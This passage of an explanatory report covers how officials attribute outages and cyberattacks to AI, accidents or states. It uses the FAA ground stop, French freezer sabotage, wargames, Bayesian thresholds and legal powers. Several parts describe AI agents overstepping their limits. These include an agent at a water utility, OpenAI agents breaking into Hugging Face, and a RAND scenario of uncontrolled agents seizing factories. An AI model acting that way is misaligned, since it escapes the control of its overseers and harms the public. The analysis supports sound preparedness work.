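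When reporters asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI had caused the nationwide ground stop, he said "we can't rule out anything at this point" (Jalopnik, *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop Definitely Not Because Of New AI Air Traffic*). The company behind the SMART AI system denied any part in it. Others suspected a cyberattack or a link to a Microsoft outage the day before. The FAA ruled out SMART that evening (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*), and by the next day officials had concluded that the problem was "not a cyber issue" (Ma, 2026, *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*).

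The most useful public evidence came from the repair. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* quotes the FAA's 15 November explanation. Two sites, in Amarillo, Texas, and El Dorado, Arkansas, had flooded the FAA's telecommunications network with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, which disrupted radio and radar feeds at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked the two sites.

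That comes close to an experiment, and it is good evidence that the trouble came from those sites and not from SMART. An attacker could still have tampered with the routers there, but investigators had both routers. FOX 4's *FAA ground stop* reports that engineers from the FAA, Juniper and Cisco were helping L3Harris test them, and that the FBI was also involved in the investigation. A technician had been installing a router in El Dorado that same day, so an accident needed no further assumptions. The FAA said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, which doesn't prove that none occurred but seems enough to make an accident much more likely than an attack.

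Investigators often start by asking what changed recently, so it was reasonable to suspect SMART. The router in Arkansas was also a recent change, but only the national AI rollout had been in the news.

The cause is less settled than the location. L3Harris (2026) said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The next day, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress, "We had a bad installation." According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), he said that the fibre line had an undetected defect, and that the technician had gone ahead despite difficulties and sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise,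 which owns the routers' maker, Juniper, had earlier said of the routers, "They did not fail."

These accounts could all be partly true. A router can work as its maker intended and still be incompatible with a neighbouring device, and a careful technician might have stopped before the incompatibility caused problems. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much each factor contributed. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation and complained that L3Harris had not handed over network logs. L3Harris said that FAA officials had been able to access the logs since 14 November.

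Ruling out SMART also doesn't rule out AI. If a technician had used a chatbot to draft a router's settings, testing the router would not reveal it. Nothing suggests that anyone did so here, but investigators would have to ask about it specifically.

Services at Microsoft, Apple, Workday and several large banks also failed around the same time. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports that the White House said on 18 November that there was no indication of a coordinated attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organisations had taken systems offline to patch weaknesses and that some had not restarted properly. That could produce a cluster of failures without anyone coordinating them. Clayton's explanation fits the ground stop poorly, since the ground stop began with a router installation, but it may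 still be right about most of the other outages. The FAA and White House statements did not link any of the outages to AI.

### Sabotage that looks like a broken freezer

In the French supermarket attacks, deliberate damage looked like equipment failure. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, refrigeration systems failed at about 700 sites. Food spoiled, and fires started in at least 15 places. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French government's account of the attack, explains that the attackers had reset the defrosting controls to high temperatures.

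A shop manager with one warm freezer would reasonably call a repairer. Hundreds of warm freezers on the same night suggest a common cause, but not necessarily a malicious one, since a faulty update from a shared supplier could do the same. The altered settings and signs of remote access pointed to sabotage. On 12 October, Journal du Net's *Une cyberattaque détruit des stocks alimentaires chez Intermarché et Coopérative U* (2026) already described the incident as a cyberattack.

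Naming the attackers took another 28 days. On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and listed four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers' servers had also been scanning industrial equipment, with techniques that the unit was known to use.
- The attackers used FOFA, a scanning tool that the unit favours.
- A propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.
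- The servers held traces of Farsi.

The shared servers are probably the strongest of the four pieces of evidence, since other people can use FOFA, a propagandist can publicise someone else's work, and an attacker can plant a few words of Farsi. Together the four make a reasonable case, because a false flag would have had to reproduce all of them. Iran rejected the accusation the next day.

France was the first government to blame anyone formally, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), but its finding and the evidence it listed concern only the October attack on France. In early November, hackers struck refrigeration at food shops in Sweden, Ireland, the Netherlands and elsewhere. The headline of The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) links Shahid Kaveh to the European attacks in general.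 The unit is an obvious suspect for the November attacks, though the French attack had also shown other hackers what was possible.

American investigators have had more trouble with an earlier case. In August, freezers and refrigerators warmed up overnight at shops on several US military bases. The Pentagon called this a "possible refrigeration disruption". According to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), two former officials said investigators were treating the failures as a cyberattack and had some evidence pointing to Iran, but not high confidence. As of 10 November, the Pentagon had not said publicly whether there had been an attack.

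None of the four French items concerns AI. The claim that these attackers use it comes mainly from Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero investigated an attack on an Israeli food plant in May. He told the US broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the attackers had quickly learned how the freezers' controllers worked. He said they then tried settings at a rate that "wasn't human" until they destroyed a compressor. An ordinary script could explain the speed, since CERT-FR says that Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024. The quick learning suggests AI more strongly, but the attackers also destroyed forensic evidence, so it may be impossible to check. AI assistance is plausible, but confidence in that assessment is low.

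### Most outages are ordinary

Before looking at the details of an outage, investigators can ask how often each kind of cause occurs, which is its base rate. Of the serious telecoms incidents reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for 2021, system failures caused more than half and malicious actions caused fewer than one in ten. These figures cover one industry and predate today's AI agents, but they suggest that an investigator without other evidence should start by treating a system failure as more likely than a malicious action.

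In three of the cases above, people suspected an attack or AI on the first day:

| Incident | Suspicion on the first day | What officials found | Time to a detailed official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Cyberattack | Excessive voltage | 50 days |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Cyberattack | Cyberattack | 28 days |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | AI tool or cyberattack | Router installation, details disputed | 18 days |

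The one correct guess was based on specific evidence, since investigators could see that someone had changed the settings. The other two were based mostly on the size of the failure and on what was in the news. A large failure in a tightly connected system doesn't need a large cause, even though it feels as if it should. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, finds it disturbing that routine maintenance could do what people would expect only from a skilled enemy.

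However, a base rate is only as reliable as the investigations behind it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outages, AI contributes to 30, but investigators check for it in only 100, chosen at random. They will find about three cases, and if the published rate is calculated over all 1,000 outages, it will be 0.3 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent. The low figure then gives investigators a reason not to check the next outage. They are especially likely to record an outage as "human error" when an operator accepted bad advice from an AI system or a technician consulted a chatbot without telling anyone.

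The share of all outages caused by AI can also be the wrong base rate. At the water utility, an AI agent had permission to use the account that sent the commands, so the failure should be compared with other outages where an agent could have changed the system that failed. AI presumably causes a larger share of those. Nobody seems to have counted them, and the share will change as more companies give agents this kind of access.

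Even an investigator who thinks AI is an unlikely cause has reason to secure the agent's records on the first morning, because the vendor may delete the session, and it can't be recovered afterward. Securing the records early wastes perhaps an hour if the cause turns out to be a faulty router.

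## How sure must officials be before they act?

Officials can secure an AI agent's records on a weak suspicion because a mistake would do little harm. A military strike on a suspected attacker needs far better evidence. Most emergency measures, such as cutting off a data centre, fall between the two, and officials need a way to decide how much evidence each one requires. Researchers have studied how people make this decision in tabletop exercises, where a group discusses its response to an invented crisis.

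### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise named Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Each two-hour run had two turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

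In every run, participants spent the first turn debating who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on it. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

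Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The conflict is clearest in the response to China, since a government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking it for urgent technical help. The responses to terrorists and to an AI agent seem easier to combine, because both call for Chinese cooperation.

Participants also looked for what they called "no-regret" options, or cause-neutral measures. They named several:

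- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

They doubted that the government could do all of this. In every run they questioned whether the United States could shut down large numbers of connected machines, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Some of the actions listed as "no-regret" could also be regretted. Writing a plan carries little risk, but officials may isolate a data centre that a hospital depends on and later find that it was clean.

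RAND ran Robot Insurgency only four times, with 50 participants in total. Its later exercise on an AI-generated virus had ten runs and 119 participants, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026). Robot Insurgency's participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts, 15 of them junior. Eleven of the officials were in the same run, so the other three groups consisted mostly of analysts imagining what officials would do. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

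The exercise had no comparison group either. Every group began without knowing the culprit, so we can't tell from the results how much better or faster a group would have decided if it had known. RAND has suggested giving future participants the means to attribute the attack quickly. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* describes a wargame that compared a version with a state attacker to one with a non-state attacker, and randomised the order of the attacks.

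RAND's designers also wrote the scenario so that an AI culprit would emerge, because they wanted to explore loss of control. People who join an exercise about advanced AI already have some reason to suspect an AI. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a July 2026 exercise for members of Congress and their staff in which AI was instead a tool in suspected Chinese attacks on ports, railways and airports. In a real crisis, officials may not get a second turn in which someone tells them who was responsible.

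Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complains that news media treat invented AI catastrophes as evidence that the threat is real. He was writing about exercises inside AI companies, but his warning also applies to Robot Insurgency. It provides some evidence that decision-makers would first want to know who was behind such an attack, but no evidence about how likely one is.

### How doubt affects a response

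The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three wargames in which a foreign state was the main suspect in a deadly cyberattack on the United States. At the end of each game, participants were asked whether the country was at war. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) reports the results.

| Suspect | Deaths in the story | Confidence in the attribution | "Are we at war?" | Military response discussed |
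|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A handful, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 said yes | Limited moves, such as sending troops to Poland |
| China | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 said yes | Sending forces to defend Taiwan |
| Iran | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 said yes | Immediate strikes |

In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another suspected activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had reached no conclusion. Some participants wanted to accuse Russia anyway, and one said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others wanted to wait, partly because they would have trouble persuading allies to support retaliation.

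Harding and colleagues conclude that doubt about whether a government was responsible led to slower and more tentative responses. The table alone can't establish this, because the number of deaths and the strength of the suspect also changed from game to game. Participants may have held back against Russia, for example, because it has nuclear weapons. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose 30 to 40 more games to separate the causes. The transcripts are better evidence than the table, since participants gave doubt about the attacker's identity as a reason for holding back.

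Most of the CSIS participants said the attacker's intent didn't matter, but RAND's participants wanted a way to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one. This may be because the CSIS suspects were all human, while RAND's participants had to consider an AI agent. Ignoring intent would be dangerous if the attacker were an AI agent. A Chinese company that had lost control of the agent might be the best source of help in stopping it, and an American strike on China would make that help very hard to get.

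Other exercises have produced similar delays. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven "societal warfare" games describes a Chinese influence campaign that exploits anger about AI before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond.

Knowing the cause doesn't always speed up a response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the exercise scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew this, but still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis.

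An election exercise in Arizona is a more encouraging example. On 15 and 16 December 2023, officials from 14 of the state's 15 counties, along with police and others, faced AI-written phishing messages, AI-made photographs of an election official apparently committing a crime, and a faked recording of a state official telling offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that didn't exist. The organisers mostly did not tell participants what was AI-made until the end of the second day.

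According to the Brennan Center for Justice, by the second day many participants in the exercise were asking callers for credentials and checking what they heard in group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police. Election workers, like the voters who received the New Hampshire calls, need to know whether a message is genuine but don't need to know what produced it. The exercise didn't measure how well such checks would work on a real election day, when nobody has been warned to expect tricks and a busy office may not answer.

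### A worked example

The rest of the problem is easier to see with numbers. All the figures in this example are invented, as is the attack.

Suppose a cyberattack has disrupted several cities and investigators have ruled out equipment failure. They are considering whether the attacker was a state, criminals or an AI agent acting without authorisation. From past cases, they put the chances at 60, 30 and 10 per cent respectively. These are the prior probabilities, the estimates they hold before considering a new clue.

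The attacking software has spent two days in systems that hold nothing worth stealing or destroying. The investigators estimate the probability of seeing this behaviour at 0.1 if a state is responsible, 0.1 if criminals are, and 0.8 if an unauthorised agent is.

The investigators use Bayes' rule to combine the two sets of numbers. They multiply each prior probability by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of the three products to get the posterior probabilities.

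| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the clue | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 35% |
| Criminals | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 18% |
| Unauthorised agent | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.17 | 100% |

The 0.8 is the chance of seeing the clue if an agent was responsible, not the chance that an agent was responsible. The second chance is lower because an agent was an unlikely explanation to begin with. The clue multiplies the odds of an agent against a state by eight, from 1 to 6 up to 8 to 6. It doesn't change the odds of a state against criminals, because the clue is equally unlikely in both cases.

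An unauthorised agent is now the most likely single explanation, but its probability is still slightly below half. A newspaper could accurately report that an AI agent was the most likely culprit, and most readers would probably come away too confident that an agent was responsible.

The result also depends on the clue being genuine. A state might send its software into worthless systems to make the attack look like the work of a stray agent. If investigators think this fairly plausible, they might raise the probability of seeing the clue in a state attack from 0.1 to 0.4. The probability that a state was responsible then rises to 69 per cent, and the probability that it was an agent falls to 23 per cent.

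Investigators can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability that an agent was responsible from 47 to 88 per cent, but only if it was independent of the first. Reports from two security companies that are based on the same log count as one clue.

### When the evidence is good enough

Now suppose that officials are considering a measure that is worth taking only if a particular explanation is true. Let *p* be the probability that it is true. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting if it is true, and *C* the net cost of acting if it is false, both compared with not acting. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so on average acting is better when

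*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the rule:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The officials in the example are weighing two measures. Isolating several data centres where copies of an agent may be running would prevent a great deal of harm if the agent exists, and would inconvenience the data centres' customers if it doesn't. Retaliating against the suspected state would have some value as a deterrent if the state is guilty, but could start a war with an innocent country if it isn't.

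| Measure | Benefit if right (*B*) | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Probability needed | Probability now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate data centres, in case of an agent | 900 | 100 | 10% | 47% | Act |
| Retaliate against the state | 100 | 900 | 90% | 35% | Don't act |

Whether officials should act on an explanation therefore depends on more than whether it is probably true. Before the clue arrived, they thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a state was responsible, which was already too low for retaliation. After it arrived, they should isolate the data centres even though there is a 53 per cent chance that no agent is involved. Whether the law allows this is a separate question.

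The rule also suggests why the participants in Robot Insurgency cared so much about China. If the officials in the example retaliate and the state turns out to be innocent, the chance that an AI agent was responsible is 72 per cent (47 out of the remaining 65). They would then need other countries' help to contain the agent, just after attacking one of those countries. The harm of a mistake should include the loss of that country's help, as well as the "unnecessary military conflict" that the Council on Foreign Relations warns about in its work on ambiguity in cyberspace.

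Officials don't need the threshold for a truly cause-neutral measure. If disconnecting an infected machine does more good than harm whoever infected it, they should disconnect it whatever the probabilities are. Isolating whole data centres doesn't qualify in this example, because it leads to a loss of 100 if there is no agent. RAND's participants may therefore have drawn their list too broadly. Isolating a data centre with clear signs of intrusion is probably worthwhile whatever the cause, but whether to isolate one because an agent might have reached it depends on how likely an agent is.

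Measures that make sense whatever caused the incident can compete for the same engineers, even if each takes little work. An official who orders several at once may get none of them done in time.

### Act now or wait for more evidence?

Waiting is useful only if new evidence might change the decision. Suppose an AI company's telemetry could raise the probability that an AI agent is involved to 60 per cent or lower it to 30 per cent. Officials should isolate the data centres in either case, so they gain nothing by waiting for the telemetry.

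Suppose instead that the telemetry would settle the matter completely but take a day to arrive. Acting now has an expected value of 0.47 × 900 − 0.53 × 100, or about 370. Waiting would avoid the risk of isolating the data centres for nothing, but would give any agent another day to spread. If that reduces the benefit of isolation from 900 to 600, the expected value of waiting is 0.47 × 600, or about 280, so the officials should act now. Waiting would be better only if the delay reduced the benefit by less than about 110.

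For retaliation, waiting has the higher expected value. Retaliating now has an expected value of about −550. If the officials wait for conclusive evidence and retaliate only if the state is guilty, the expected value is 0.35 × 100, or 35. Waiting would still be better even if the delay halved the value of retaliating.

Officials may need to wait for some time. To raise their confidence in the state's guilt from 35 to 90 per cent, they would need further evidence that is more than 16 times as likely to appear if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. Russian comments in a configuration file would be far too weak, but an intercepted order might be strong enough.

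One participant in the CSIS games complained that the group needed to "hurry up and wait", but in the example that is sensible advice. Officials can isolate data centres today and decide next month whether to retaliate, because the two decisions require different amounts of evidence and delaying them has different consequences.

Waiting to retaliate may also do less harm than officials fear. In the Russia game, participants with cyber expertise warned that the United States had no cyber response ready and would need weeks to prepare one. An accusation on the first day would not have made that response available any sooner, and investigators could keep working while it was being prepared.

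Participants in Robot Insurgency said that the prospect of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This makes sense for measures that would stop the attacks, because waiting does more harm when more attacks may follow. But it is a poor reason to retaliate early, because striking the wrong country wouldn't stop the next attack.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody knows these probabilities. There is no long record of unauthorised attacks by AI agents from which to calculate a prior of 10 per cent, and another team might have started with 2 or 20 per cent. The arithmetic can make a guess look like a measurement. It can also help an official who has already decided to retaliate justify the decision, since someone can usually find inputs that produce the desired answer.

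One option is to express uncertainty as a range of probabilities. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for cases where evidence conflicts or an attacker may have planted it. An analyst gives each piece of background evidence a probability with a margin of error, such as 0.7 ± 0.2. The system calculates the lowest and highest probabilities a statement could have, given all of those inputs. A separate part handles conflicting arguments about who was responsible and shows analysts which argument defeated which.

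A simpler version of the same idea works for the example. Suppose the prior probability of an agent could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent, with a state still twice as likely as criminals. After the clue, the probability of an agent is between 14 and 67 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent needed for isolation. The probability of a state is between 22 and 57 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent needed for retaliation. The investigators could therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the prior and still recommend the same actions.

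If the clue were only twice as likely under the agent explanation as under the others, a prior of 2 per cent would give a posterior of about 4 per cent, which is too low for isolation, while a prior of 20 per cent would give 33 per cent. Ranges would then show the officials that their disagreement about the prior matters, but wouldn't resolve it.

The costs and benefits are also uncertain, and an error in them can matter as much as an error in attribution. If the data centres run hospital systems, a mistaken isolation might cost 1,000 instead of 100. The probability needed to act would then rise from 10 to 53 per cent, so 47 per cent would no longer be enough. Officials might therefore do better to check who uses the data centres than to continue debating who was responsible.

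The words that intelligence agencies use for probabilities also stand for ranges. On the American scale, "unlikely" starts at 20 per cent, so a minister who read that an unauthorised agent was "unlikely" could still have good reason to isolate the data centres. "Very likely" starts at 80 per cent, so a minister who read that a state was "very likely" responsible would have to ask for a number to learn whether the probability was at least 90 per cent.

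Another reply is to do without probabilities and choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret means the difference between the result of an action and the best result available under the same explanation. If officials isolate the data centres, their worst regret is 100. If they don't, it is 900, so they should isolate them. If they retaliate, their worst regret is 900, and if they hold back, it is 100, so they should hold back.

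Minimising the worst regret gives the same answers as before, but the method has a serious flaw. Officials choosing between acting and not acting would act whenever *B* is larger than *C*, which is what the threshold rule would recommend if *p* were always 50 per cent. Suppose that an agent was behind one outage in 1,000, and officials isolated data centres after every outage. They would gain 900 once and lose 100 on 999 occasions, a net loss of 99,000. The method makes sense only once there is real evidence for an explanation.

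A more practical reply is to take reversible steps first. Officials might isolate the data centres for six hours and then review the decision. If that means a loss of 20 when there is no agent and a gain of 500 when there is one, the probability needed to justify it falls to about 4 per cent. Investigators can also use the six hours to look for better evidence, especially if engineers disconnect the machines from the network but leave them switched on, which preserves the data in memory.

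Even a reversible step may have permanent effects. Engineers can reconnect a hospital's network in a minute, but that won't undo any harm to a patient whose treatment was delayed that morning. Temporary measures also tend to last, because the official who ends one will get the blame if the attack resumes. Setting an expiry time in advance would help, since someone would then have to justify continuing the measure.

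These replies don't turn guesses into knowledge, but together they weaken the objection considerably. Officials who refuse to state a probability still have to choose, and a decision not to isolate the data centres implies that they think the chance of an agent is below 10 per cent, or that they estimate the harms differently. If they write down their numbers, a colleague can see which of these they believe and challenge it. The approach is weakest when the range is wide, the measure is irreversible and delay is harmful, because officials must then rely on judgement rather than a formula.

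### What Bayesian networks add

The worked example had one clue, but a real investigation may have dozens, many of them connected. Investigators can map these connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point, or node, is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows how one variable affects another. When someone enters new evidence at one node, software updates the probabilities at the rest.

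In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks to judge when AI makes cyber threats intolerable. They criticise AI companies' existing thresholds because many rely only on what a model can do. A network could also include attackers' behaviour and the strength of defences. Their case study breaks AI-assisted phishing into variables such as how convincing the messages are and how often defences detect them.

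They address the risk from AI models in general, not how to find the culprit in a particular incident, but several of their methods carry over. Investigators can use a network to infer causes from effects and to show that two clues come from the same source. If both security companies relied on one log, the network would have arrows from the log to both reports, and doubts about the log would weaken both.

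Jackson and colleagues also describe a way to combine expert opinion with sparse data, which is relevant to the complaint about guesses. The method treats an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert estimates that unauthorised agents cause 10 per cent of such attacks, and this counts as 20 cases, two of them caused by agents. If investigators then solve five real cases and find that agents caused three, the new estimate is five out of 25, or 20 per cent. The expert's guess has less effect on the estimate as real cases accumulate.

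Analysts can also change one input at a time to see which affects the result most, so they know what to investigate first. They can test a network on incidents that its builders didn't use. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted campaigns such as GTG-1002 from earlier data.

The method has substantial limits, many of which the researchers acknowledge. Data on AI-enabled incidents are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies' reports may exaggerate some threats. A network also simplifies reality, sometimes by treating an attack as either a success or a failure. Someone has to keep its numbers and structure up to date. Nobody could build a good network from scratch on the day of an attack, but a team that had already built one might update it within hours.

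Jackson and colleagues also stress that statistics can't determine how much risk is intolerable, and that the companies and governments that control such risks often aren't the people who bear them. Statistics can't determine *B* and *C* in the threshold rule either. A network might help establish a 47 per cent probability of an agent, but somebody still has to decide how many hours without hospital records are worth accepting to stop it. Officials can discuss that with hospitals before a crisis, when nobody yet knows which explanation the answer will favour.

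## Which powers to intervene depend on knowing the cause?

Officials need legal authority to order the isolation of a data centre, even when the evidence justifies it. Some powers require them to name a government first, or at least to show that a threat came from abroad. Others can be used whenever people face serious harm, whatever its cause. The table starts with the powers that require the most knowledge of the cause.

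| Instrument | Who may use it | Trigger | Must the cause or author be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures (international law) | The injured state | Another state has broken an international obligation | Yes, the responsible state |
| Self-defence (UN Charter, Article 51) | The attacked state and states that help it | An armed attack | Yes, the attacker, though states dispute whether it must be a state |
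| Election-interference sanctions (US Executive Order 13848) | The Treasury secretary, consulting others | Interference by a foreign government or its agents | Yes, a link to a foreign government |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, IEEPA (US) | The president | An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | Partly: a substantially foreign source |
| Grid security emergency (US Federal Power Act) | The energy secretary, once the president has identified the emergency | A malicious electronic act, a physical attack or a geomagnetic storm | Partly: the kind of cause |
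| Due diligence (international law) | A state harmed from another's territory | The other state knowingly allowed the harmful use | Partly: the territory, but not the author |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | The European Commission | A breach of the rules, or a systemic risk | Partly: the model |
| Emergency Response Law (China) | Governments at several levels | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm | Partly: the type of event |
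| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | The president | Any national emergency for radio; war or a threat of war for wire networks | Not for radio |
| Necessity (international law) | The threatened state | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No |
| Stafford Act emergency (US) | The president, usually at a governor's request | A need for federal help to save lives or protect property | No |
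| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (UK) | The King in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | No, unless ministers rely on war or terrorism |

Most of the instruments at the top let a government punish or coerce somebody, so it makes sense that the government must first identify the right target. Several at the bottom let it protect or help people. An order to switch off a model is harder to classify, because it protects the public by coercing a company that may have done nothing wrong.

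### International law when no state gave the order

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as disabling another state's servers, that a state takes to make the other state stop breaking international law. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Countermeasures can't involve force, and a state may use them only against the state responsible for the original wrong. According to the Commission's commentary, a government that misjudges the situation acts at its own risk and may itself have broken the law.

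Much therefore depends on who ran the agent. Malik and colleagues argue that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, the state is responsible for what the system does, because the command is an organ of the state. The state would be responsible even if no person had chosen the target. Park, Park and James (2017) explain in *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* that a state also answers for its organs when they exceed their instructions. An unauthorised action by a military agent could thus justify countermeasures, just as an ordered attack could.

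A state is generally responsible for what a private company's agent does only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, and the standard is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan contra rebels, although it had helped to finance, organise and equip them and to select their targets. If a company has lost control of its agent, no government is directing the agent either. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a French ministry. France couldn't have taken countermeasures against the United States merely because OpenAI is American. It could still have taken unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, which don't require proof that anyone broke the law.

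Malik and colleagues cite the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide by international legal experts, under which tracing an operation to government infrastructure is usually not enough to show that the government was responsible. An AI agent that moves between hijacked computers could easily pass through a ministry's servers on its way to a hospital's.

Necessity can excuse a response even when nobody knows who caused the incident. Under the Commission's Article 25, the response must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it affects. Park and colleagues note that the first edition of the Tallinn Manual (2013) applied this rule to cyber operations of unclear origin, so a state might be entitled to hack back if it had no other way to prevent further attacks.

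The conditions for pleading necessity are strict. A government that disables foreign servers to stop an AI agent from attacking its hospitals would lose the defence if a phone call to the hosting company would have worked, and probably also if the servers kept another country's hospitals running. A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, which could exclude a country whose own military had released the agent.

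States may use force in self-defence only after an armed attack (some would also allow it when one is imminent). The Tallinn experts judged whether an operation was an armed attack by its scale and effects, and thought a use of force that injures people or destroys property would be enough. On that reading, hackers who infected about 3,200 South Korean military computers in 2016 and stole confidential documents did not commit an armed attack, because stealing information doesn't count. The French freezer attack started fires and spoiled food, so it might qualify, though probably few governments would want the threshold that low.

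A state that uses force in self-defence must also be able to prove who attacked it. In 1987 and 1988 the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile struck one ship and a mine damaged another. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim of self-defence. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and considered whether the attacks had been aimed at the United States. An AI agent that shut down a power grid while trying to pass a test might not be aiming at any country. States also disagree about whether a private group can commit an armed attack, and an agent that nobody directs is even further from the usual case of an attack by a state.

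Due diligence is more promising. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because they couldn't have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had given no warning. The court was willing to rely on inference because Albania controlled the territory where better evidence might have been.

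Applied to AI, this duty would let a victim hold a state responsible for ignoring a dangerous agent in its data centres, even if nobody knew who had launched it. But the state is responsible only if it knows about the agent, and the American government could hardly have recognised OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. States also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France accepts that it does, while Britain said in 2021 that there wasn't yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule.

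In the same case, the court held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. After the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. A government that breaks into a foreign data centre to find out whether an agent is there might face the same objection.

The laws of war also assume that people make the important decisions. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian Cyber Operations* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) considers how this rule applies to volunteer hackers. A volunteer who launches an AI-written script is taking a direct part, as is one who approves each step an agent proposes. But a volunteer who sets a broad goal and leaves a group of agents to choose and carry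 out the attacks may not be, because the harm doesn't follow in one causal step and no other people carry out the operation. Existing guidance would put that volunteer in the same category as someone who designs weapons.

Someone who lays a mine does take a direct part in hostilities, even though the mine explodes later. Saito and colleagues distinguish this from the volunteer's case by how much each person decided in advance. The mine-layer built the decision into the device, whereas the agents made most of their decisions after the volunteer had left. If they are right, a volunteer could, perversely, gain legal protection by handing more of the attack to the agents.

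### The United States

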